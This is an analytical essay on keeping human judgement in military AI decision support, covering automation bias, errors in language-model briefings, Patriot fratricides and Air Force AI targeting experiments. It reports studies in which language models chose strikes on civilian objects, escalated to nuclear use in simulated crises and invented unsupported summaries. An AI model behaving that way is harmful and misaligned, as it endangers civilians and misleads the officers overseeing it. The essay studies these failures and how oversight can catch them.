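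However, none of the 13 participants was a security analyst, and the software learned from simulated analysts. The trial also compared having the assistant with not having it, and no group saw a recommendation. The gain could therefore have come from choosing relevant information rather than from leaving out the recommendation.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant used by analysts in a real security centre. The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of their time collecting evidence from separate systems, so they had the assistant collect it and draft a report, and left the decision to the analyst. Experienced staff used the assistant for four months. Its use was voluntary, so even a large difference between users and non-users would not show that the assistant caused it.

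Evidence and a recommendation can also work together. Zelun Tony Zhang's doctoral thesis found that lay users were especially likely to follow an AI too readily when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. For pilots who may have to divert to another airport, he proposed software that helps them throughout the flight, for instance by tracking which airports remain usable, instead of producing an answer at the end. In a 2024 study with 32 professional pilots, Zhang and colleagues found that this continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system covered, and that they decided faster when the support came with recommendations.

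### Is the extra step worth it?

People who object to added steps argue that a slow approval makes the whole system slow. A 30-second wait would be longer than the entire disputed 20-second review in Gaza. Users may also refuse to cooperate. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who worried that AI would add friction to their work. The paper also cites earlier research in which emergency staff often disregarded tools that seemed cumbersome. An officer who has to enter an answer before seeing the machine's could just enter anything.

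Their opponents reply that an approval is hardly a check if the officer has formed no view of her own. In the launcher example, suppose an analyst who hasn't seen the software's label correctly identifies 80% of launchers and mistakes 20% of other vehicles for launchers. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, her agreement multiplies the odds that a flag is right by four. A flag on the forest track goes from 89% to 97% likely to be right, which is enough for a commander who requires 90%. On the main road it goes from 27% to 60%. If she saw the labels first and accepted them all, her agreement would leave both figures unchanged.

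That calculation overstates how much the analyst adds, because she and the software are looking at the same picture and will often make the same mistakes. The argument for having her answer first is stronger when she has a separate source, such as a patrol report, and when she is good at the task. An analyst who calls half of all vehicles launchers, regardless of what they are, adds no information by answering first.

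The objectors are right about a missile a few seconds away. The officer can't form a useful independent view in that time, so the best she can get is an immediate recommendation with the one or two readings that could refute it. An aircraft that takes seven minutes to approach gives her more time. The clinicians formed their views while the report was still coming in, and an officer could likewise form and record hers without delaying anything. But a view recorded early can stick, as the label "F-14" did aboard the Vincennes, and a machine's label could stick too.

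The case for judging first is strongest for buildings on a list of planned targets. A reviewer could look at a recent picture of a site and write down what it seems to be before seeing what the database calls it. At Minab, a reviewer who had not seen the label "Guard Corps facility" might have described a football field and brightly painted buildings. Reviewing 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, or a little over four hours for a staff of 20. The method depends on having a recent picture, and it would not expose a military site disguised as a school.

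A staff without those hours could hide the label for only some of its targets, such as those near homes. Mixing sequences may have a drawback, though. Swaroop and colleagues found that, without a timer, people who sometimes had to work without immediate advice followed it more readily when they did get it, including when it was wrong. The effect disappeared with a timer running, perhaps because people in a hurry were already following so much of the bad advice.

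## What changes when a language model writes the briefing?

Armed forces have begun to use language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, to write briefings. These models can summarise many reports, answer questions in ordinary language and draft options. A single program may supply all eight of the items a commander needs to know, so any mistake it makes can affect several of them. The commander can't check a written briefing the way an analyst checks a yellow box on a picture, by looking at what is inside it, because two sentences may rest on forty reports that the commander has no time to read.

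### What is already in use

Sean Batir was chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces American intelligence from maps and imagery. In an interview with Manson that CSIS relays, he said language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Maven users can also upload documents for analysis and work with assistants that draw on their organisation's information.

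Military use of language models is wide and growing. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, some of which give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Just over 30,000 people, or about one user in forty, had received training through the platform. Maven now also handles logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), so a drafted option can depend on fuel and supply records as well as intelligence.

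In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. It gives no figure for how long a commander has to judge the options. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

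NGA has gone furthest in removing people from the product itself. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was already circulating intelligence that "has not been touched by human hands". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that each such product has a label, "machine-generated GEOINT", which also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. (The label covers automatic products in general, and some of them may not involve a language model.)

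Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes something similar as a plan for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. The article illustrates the plan with Whitworth's remark about "no human hands". Breaking Defense had quoted the same words a year before the planned date, about products already in circulation. Someone who read only the later article could mistake an existing practice for a future one.

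There is no public confirmation that Maven met the June date. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that in June Rear Admiral Michael Baker, an NGA operations official, described analysts working out what an image means after computer vision has processed it, so people evidently still do some of the interpretation.

### How three reports become two sentences

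Suppose that at 11:00 an officer asks a language model, "What evidence is there of a launcher near the village?" The model has three reports, and these are the relevant lines from each.

| Time | Sender | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Drone crew | Long vehicle under trees at north edge of village, partly covered. Possible launcher, possibly timber lorry. Two people beside it. |
| 07:25 | Brigade intelligence | Possible launcher north of village, per drone report. |
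| 09:40 | Foot patrol | Lorries loading timber on north side of village. Tree line not visible from our route. |

The model answers:

"Multiple sources confirm a missile launcher at the northern edge of the village, with a two-man crew. A patrol reports continued vehicle activity nearby and no civilians."

This invented answer is clear and grammatical, and most of its words have some basis in the reports, but almost every phrase is misleading.

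| In the summary | In the reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple sources confirm" | One sighting, which brigade repeated | Merged sources look like independent confirmation |
| "a missile launcher" | A possible launcher or timber lorry | The caveat and the alternative are gone |
| "with a two-man crew" | Two people, not identified | The model invented their role |
| No time given | The drone crew saw the vehicle at 06:10 | A sighting almost five hours old looks current |
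| "continued vehicle activity" | Lorries loading timber | Evidence for an innocent explanation now seems to support the threat |
| "no civilians" | The patrol did not mention civilians and could not see the trees | An unchecked site looks like an empty one |

The merged sources alone could reverse a decision. In the earlier main-road example, a commander who requires 90% certainty would hold fire after one drone crew's confirmation (79%) but strike after two independent ones (97%). If a summary makes one crew's report look like two, she would strike on evidence she would have rejected if she had known its source.

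The officer's question contributed to the result. He asked for evidence of a launcher, so the timber was relevant only as "vehicle activity". If he had asked what the vehicle was and how anyone knew, the lorries would have been part of the answer. An accurate version is possible:

"At 06:10 one drone crew saw a long vehicle, possibly a launcher or a timber lorry, with two unidentified people beside it. Nobody has confirmed the sighting. At 09:40 a patrol saw lorries loading timber nearby but could not see this vehicle."

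This has 42 words instead of 27, which at four words a second takes about four seconds longer to read.

Staff officers make all of these mistakes too. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, Admiral Crowe repeated a false report that the plane had been descending, and the targeting staff before Minab relied on a label nobody had corrected. But a commander can ask a staff officer how he knows something. If she asks a language model why it wrote "multiple sources", it generates a new answer, which may sound just as plausible but may not describe how it produced the phrase.

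### How often summaries go wrong

Some critics expect errors on theoretical grounds. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it can't be relied on for tasks that need more. According to Defense One's summary of his argument, the model will invent things when given such a task. An agent can get round part of this limit by writing out intermediate steps or passing a calculation to other software. Condensing three short reports takes little computation, but models can still fail at it for other reasons.

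Some of the most careful measurements of language models' errors come from medicine. In 2025 Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences that a language model had written to summarise consultations. They found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. The doctors judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. If the same rate of invention applied to two-sentence military briefings, about 29 in every 1,000 would contain something invented. That may be tolerable for supply reports, but a headquarters that approves 1,000 targets in a day would need to find the 29 or so briefings with invented material.

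Language models seem to drop caveats more often than people do. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models had written of scientific texts. These summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to state a conclusion more broadly than the original text did. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies did not solve the problem. In a briefing, the same error would turn "the crew saw a possible launcher" into "there is a launcher".

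Combining documents is harder than condensing one. Belém and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise what several documents had in common on a given topic. When the documents contained nothing on the topic, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, still wrote a summary 44% of the time. If an officer asks about enemy air defences in a valley where nobody has looked for them, a model could write a confidently worded paragraph about them anyway.

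The highest error rates come from questions about the news. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in a project led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, judged about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45%, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including out-of-date information, in 20%. These are percentages of whole answers, not of sentences as in the medical study, and the assistants had to find their own sources on the open web. Newer models may do better in all these tests. None of the tests used military reports, which are full of abbreviations and sometimes contain false information planted by an enemy.

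### When the explanation is well written

A language model can also write a paragraph in support of a recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such paragraphs affect people's judgement. Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory, though the task was civilian. Each of 320 people recruited online judged 20 cases. Half the participants judged whether a student would pass a course, and half whether a person earned more than a certain income.

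All participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in about two-thirds of the student cases and three-quarters of the income cases. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw one that the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately.

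Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44). How often people followed the AI did differ (p = 0.03), though not in the expected pattern. People followed it significantly more with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive style produced a similar but less certain increase, and the increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. The type of explanation had a small effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

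Following the AI more often didn't make people more accurate, even though the AI was usually right. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement came in cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

With the prediction alone, 30% of people did better than the AI, and with neutral explanations 31% did, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive styles. These differences could be chance. People also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive text. The measured time excluded the time the explanation took to appear word by word on the screen, so the real delay was longer.

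The result with neutral explanations matters most for a briefing, because no headquarters would ask its software for persuasive text. In this experiment, neutral explanations were enough to increase agreement with wrong answers. Telling a model to write neutrally may therefore not make its briefings safe, though a headquarters might well assume that it does. However, the participants were lay people who learned after every case whether they had been right. Officers have more knowledge to test an explanation against, but they seldom get feedback so quickly.

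### Language models as military advisers

A drafted option can be accurate about the facts and still be unlawful or unwise. The US Army is testing a planning tool, COA-GPT (short for "course of action"), in experiments with soldiers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, one of the main difficulties is conveying a commander's intent to the software, so the researchers let leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. Another project, Thunderforge, is meant to draft plans and orders for the American commands in Europe and the Pacific.

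*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured what language models choose when nobody restrains them. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or LLaMA 3.1 acted for the countries involved over many turns. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's index of expected civilian casualties per target rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

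The worry remains with newer models. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play the leaders of nuclear-armed states against one another, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. But how a model plays a head of state in a game is weak evidence of how it would draft options for an artillery officer, and neither study included an officer who could refuse. Drinkall warns that his results do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

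A human baseline would also help. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found broad agreement but significant differences in particular actions, so people may also show some of the behavior that looks alarming in the models.

The wording of a question affects advice as well as summaries. In 2024 Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for free-form recommendations in a military crisis. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the recommendation more than the model's own randomness did. Two officers in the same headquarters could get different recommendations because one wrote "respond to" and the other wrote "deal with".

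The differences between Drinkall's models also matter because the model behind a briefing can be replaced. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language functions until 2026, when, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon required its suppliers to stop using it in their Pentagon work. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks. A staff that has spent a year learning where one model tends to go wrong has to start again when another replaces it, even if the screen looks exactly the same.

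### Remedies, and the seconds they cost

NGA's label is the quickest remedy, because an officer can read "machine-generated" in under a second. Whitworth hoped it would lead readers to ask questions, but they can't tell from it which sentence to question. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a text was AI-generated lowered their trust in it, which is useful only when the text is wrong. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced excessive trust but slowed decisions.

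The evidence for linking to source passages is stronger. In their 2025 experiment on written explanations, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. But the linked passage has to support the claim, or the link can falsely reassure readers who never open it. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements in GPT-4o's answers to medical questions, with web search on, had no support in the sources the model cited.

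Reading the drone crew's lines takes about five seconds and reading all three extracts takes 11, plus the time to find and open each one. An officer with 20 seconds can perhaps check one claim. Putting the crucial words on the first screen, as in "possible launcher, possibly timber lorry (drone, 06:10)", would be quicker, since they take two seconds to read. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the report, but it can't check a paraphrase this way. In the launcher example, the three extracts are almost exactly as long as the accurate summary, so the language model could have selected them and left the wording alone, though it might still select the wrong lines.

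Briefings can follow a fixed format without taking much longer. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that introduced a standard format for handing over patients between doctors, along with training. Medical errors fell by 23%, and the average spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The training may account for much of the improvement, and people rather than a language model wrote and spoke those handovers. A language model can fill an empty heading with a plausible sentence, as GPT-4o did when it summarised topics that weren't in the source material. The time of a sighting and the name of the unit that made it should therefore come straight from the message records, not from the model.

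A line on what is missing or disputed takes two or three seconds to read, and it would have restored the most important facts in the example: "One sighting only. Could be a timber lorry. No check for civilians." Students in Mercado's drone experiment rejected more bad plans when they saw a similar note. Getting the software to write the line correctly is difficult. In 2025 Fu and colleagues removed parts of documents and asked models to find the gaps by comparing the original with the shortened version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the better models at the time, scored only 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. Finding gaps in a military summary is harder because there is no complete original to compare it with. A checklist of required facts would help, because a simple program can detect that no report contains a civilian count.

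A second language model can also criticise the draft before anyone sees it. This adds computing time, but it adds reading time only when the critic finds something, and a ten-word objection takes two and a half seconds to read. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2024 that models trained as critics caught more errors planted in computer code than paid human reviewers did. The models also reported faults that did not exist, and officers who see many false objections will learn to skip objections.

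The critic needs the original reports because the two-sentence summary doesn't show that brigade was repeating the drone crew. It may also make the same mistakes as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A briefing that passes this check still rests on one drone crew's sighting, so the display should not present the critic's agreement as another source.

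## What can be settled before the decision, and when can it be slowed down?

The day before an operation, a commander can study how the software performs in fog and decide how many mistaken strikes she would accept. She won't have time for either when she has twenty seconds to decide. Of the eight items she needs, the system's reliability and the consequences of each kind of mistake change slowly enough for her staff to prepare them in advance. She can only get the current situation and the time left at the moment of decision.

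### Rules made the day before

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (CSET, 2025) advises commanders to set in advance the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and to prepare those forces to adjust the software's settings when conditions or the acceptable risk change. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A commander could therefore let her staff rely on the software's estimate of where a rocket will land, but tell them to treat its forecast of the enemy's next move as one opinion among several.

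For the launcher under the trees, an invented set of rules might look like this.

| Question | Answer agreed the day before | What the officer still needs in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the software fail? | Often wrong in fog, never tested in snow | The weather at the target |
| When may staff use its advice? | In fog, only if a second sensor agrees. In snow, not at all | Whether a second sensor has reported |
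| How sure must the commander be? | 90%, or 75% on roads closed to civilians | Which road the vehicle is on |
| Who checks what? | The analyst dates the picture, the intelligence officer traces the sources, the artillery officer looks for friendly troops | Any check that nobody has finished |

With these rules in place, the screen no longer has to show that 41 of 60 launcher labels in fog were right. It can instead show "Fog. Second sensor required, none yet", which takes a second and a half to read, about a third of the time needed for the fuller message.

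A mistake in a rule, however, affects every case the rule covers. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite a press report that Israel's Lavender system was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. A commander might think that rate tolerable for a single target, but across the 37,000 people reportedly in the database, it would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a force which knows such a rate accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it may not lawfully attack. The 10% figure comes from unnamed sources, but the reasoning applies to any threshold. A commander who sets a threshold in advance should multiply the error rate it allows by the number of decisions she expects her staff to make.

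Agreeing who checks what also helps prevent misunderstandings like the one reported after the Minab strike, when some staff had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. CSET suggests that units appoint a Responsible AI Officer, modelled on existing safety programmes, to pass on news of the software's faults and report incidents to a higher authority. But when checks are divided, each person may assume that someone else checked more carefully.

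### What the Patriot crews had not learned

Rules depend on people who understand the software, as the Patriot shootings of 2003 showed. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) writes that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the shootings.

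Patriot had a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator had to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fired unless an operator stopped it. Its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among many more objects that software could misidentify, and the Army initially advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. After crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it, while giving operators less training and staffing crews with less experienced soldiers.

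In the first shooting, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. This added a delay, but the order to end standby was in effect also an order to fire, because a ready launcher would fire at once. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and a tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the order would cause a launch. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

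An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised the training for its "rote drills". A crew could qualify by carrying out a procedure correctly, which is poor preparation for noticing when the software reports a missile that isn't there.

The Army has since accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into the training, and taught operators to question the software's labels. But in 2017 Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had the same kind of incident, particularly when events departed from the script.

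Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in showing that it should have listened. Training is also only part of the explanation, since crews can't learn where software fails if its testers never found out. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same shootings to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley also criticizes the Pentagon for fixing a system's requirements at the start and then moving in one direction through testing to field use.

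Hawley recommends practising on difficult cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check its recommendations more closely. CSET wants staff involved in lethal operations to pass an examination suited to their role, and units to renew their certification regularly. An examination that tests only which buttons to press in which order would bring back rote drills. Simulators help, but Hawley notes that the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene are the hardest to rehearse.

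### Learning from results that come late

Practice teaches an officer little if she can't connect a result with the advice that led to it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this problem with 26 video-game players, each commanding a simulated carrier group. In each of six games, the player decided once a minute, for up to seven minutes, how many of five aircraft to send to defend the carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser suggested a number for defence and another suggested a number for attack. The player had 30 seconds to answer while the battle went on, and saw the final score when the game ended.

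The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser recommended sending several together as soon as enemy aircraft arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, but after a bad game, many players who had attacked early kept the same defensive strategy and attacked later in the next game. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the same attack timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players had trouble telling which adviser's recommendations to adjust, and adjusted the wrong adviser's.

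They inferred this blame from what players changed. Holding back attackers also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so some players may have done so because they blamed the defence. All the players received their results in the same way, with a running score on the screen throughout. Without a comparison group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, the experiment can't show how much of the confusion came from the delay.

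A targeting officer has a harder time learning from mistakes than these players do. She may find out weeks later, or never, that a building was a school, and several programs and people will have contributed to the decision. CSET recommends that units document the software's flaws and users' mistakes. To show who or what went wrong, such a record has to include each recommendation, what the officer saw at the time, and what a later inspection found.

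### Testing whether officers know enough

An exercise can supply the feedback that combat does not, because its organisers know the true situation. They can plant errors and then count how many the officers catch. For instance, they might label a timber lorry as a launcher, replace this morning's picture with last year's, or present one drone crew's sighting as two.

One overall score would hide what matters most. Suppose two crews each judge 100 recommendations to strike, of which 80 are right and 20 are planted errors.

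| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Total harm, if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target | 135 | 31 |

Both crews are right 85% of the time, but Crew A does more than four times as much harm. Crew A needs practice in spotting errors, while Crew B may need evidence that the software deserves more trust. Where the exercise allows, officers should also record their own answer before they see the software's. Without that record, organisers can't tell whether officers distrusted the advice or agreed with it. This problem affected the count of rejected advice at West Point.

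Twenty planted errors are also too few for a firm conclusion about one crew. If it catches 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Planting more makes the test less realistic, because people spot errors more easily when they are common. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security services deal with this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags during ordinary shifts. A force can't safely plant false targets in a real operation, but it can scatter a few unannounced errors through a long, routine exercise.

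Endsley developed a method that helps show whether an officer who made the right decision was well informed or lucky, which a count of correct decisions cannot do. Organisers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions, such as when anyone last saw the launcher, how many separate sources reported it, and what nobody has checked. They then compare the answers with the facts in the simulation. An officer who approves the right target while believing that a five-hour-old sighting is fresh would fail this test, even though her decision would be counted as correct. Another officer may answer every question correctly and still approve a bad strike, in which case a better display is unlikely to help her.

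Endsley reported in 1995 that such pauses did not measurably change how pilots performed in her simulations. The questions could still alert officers to what the organisers consider important, so the organisers should vary them from one pause to the next.

### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force already has a suitable setting for such tests. Since 2025, it has run experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies in these experiments build AI tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

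In the second experiment, the tools matched weapons to targets. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while a human team produced three in 16 minutes. The software was therefore about 120 times faster in total and 400 times faster per option, which probably explains the claim in Breaking Defense (2025) that AI made attack plans about 400 times faster. Claude added that not all of the software's plans would work, and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

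The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. She adds that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent 20 seconds on each solution would need 100 minutes to check one problem's list.

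*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, human teams typically took 19 minutes to devise courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's were viable and tactically valid.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefings for its software. The experiment also compares the best of several tools with ordinary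 human performance. But people forgot or misremembered details from about 20 pages of briefing papers and the best tools did not, which looks like a real advantage of the software.

No published account of the second and third experiments, or of the two that followed in 2026, includes a count of the machine errors that officers caught or missed. The Air Force measured speed, the number of options and their quality. Its researchers also collected data on operators' performance and workload, so they may know more than they have published. In the third experiment the organisers watched for invented output and saw none, which is evidence about the tools and the organisers but does not show whether an officer under stress would have noticed a bad plan.

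Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and said it increased her trust. That trust was well placed if she could identify what the solutions were missing. Planting an error in the output would have tested whether she could.

The May 2026 experiment would have suited such a test especially well. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the experiment linked three tools: one identified objects, the next matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third drew up courses of action. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. Organisers could have mislabelled an object in the first tool and checked whether anyone noticed before the third had built a plan around it. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*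 reports that in July researchers gave officers and developers immediate measurements of how each trial had gone. Those measurements could include a count of missed errors.

### Who sets the deadline

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish "inherent" time scarcity, which comes from the threat, from "induced" time scarcity, which comes from pressure to keep pace with the machine.

Amoroso and colleagues give nuclear warning as an example of a deadline imposed by a threat, since a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch. Advocates of AI hope that it would detect a launch sooner, giving leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system could raise a rare false alarm, so leaders would have to verify its warnings, which might use up the minutes gained. They don't estimate how much time AI would save or how much verification would take. Leaders had to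 verify warnings before AI too, so only the additional checking would reduce the time saved. Whether or not AI saves time overall, leaders can't postpone the missile's arrival, so any further time has to come from preparing in advance.

Amoroso and colleagues use Gaza as an example of a deadline the military set for itself. *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military went from generating 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and quoted a source who compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrules the software takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows its bad advice can blame the software.

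If those press reports are accurate, the headquarters could have slowed down without approving fewer targets. Reviewing 100 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, or under seven hours each for five people. Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process at high-stakes decisions, and want states to write such protections into a treaty or, failing that, into military manuals. Before designers or states act, a commander can stop measuring performance by the number of approvals and let any reviewer postpone a strike on a target that will still be there later.

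Delay can also kill people. A launcher that escapes while an officer waits for a second picture may fire on a town that evening, and soldiers under attack may die waiting for artillery support. Slower targeting might prolong a war. After the F-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. He also thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because they could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each shot.

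The Air Force makes a broader case for speed. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that American forces must make decisions faster than any adversary. Competing on speed makes the two kinds of deadline harder to distinguish. An enemy who expects a strike within an hour will move his launchers before then, so the pace one side chose becomes a deadline for both. Amoroso and colleagues see that competition as the danger and want states to restrain it. A single commander can't restrain it, because the enemy will still move his launchers if she slows down alone.

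The argument from competition is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. An attacker may still have a reason to hurry, since a surprise attack on many sites works only if the strikes come close together. But the commander can strike the sites she is sure of on schedule and hold back the doubtful ones. By waiting, she risks losing those few targets rather than the surprise of the whole operation.

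She also has to decide how to use the extra time. At Minab, another review of the same database entry might have changed nothing, but a new satellite picture could have shown the school.
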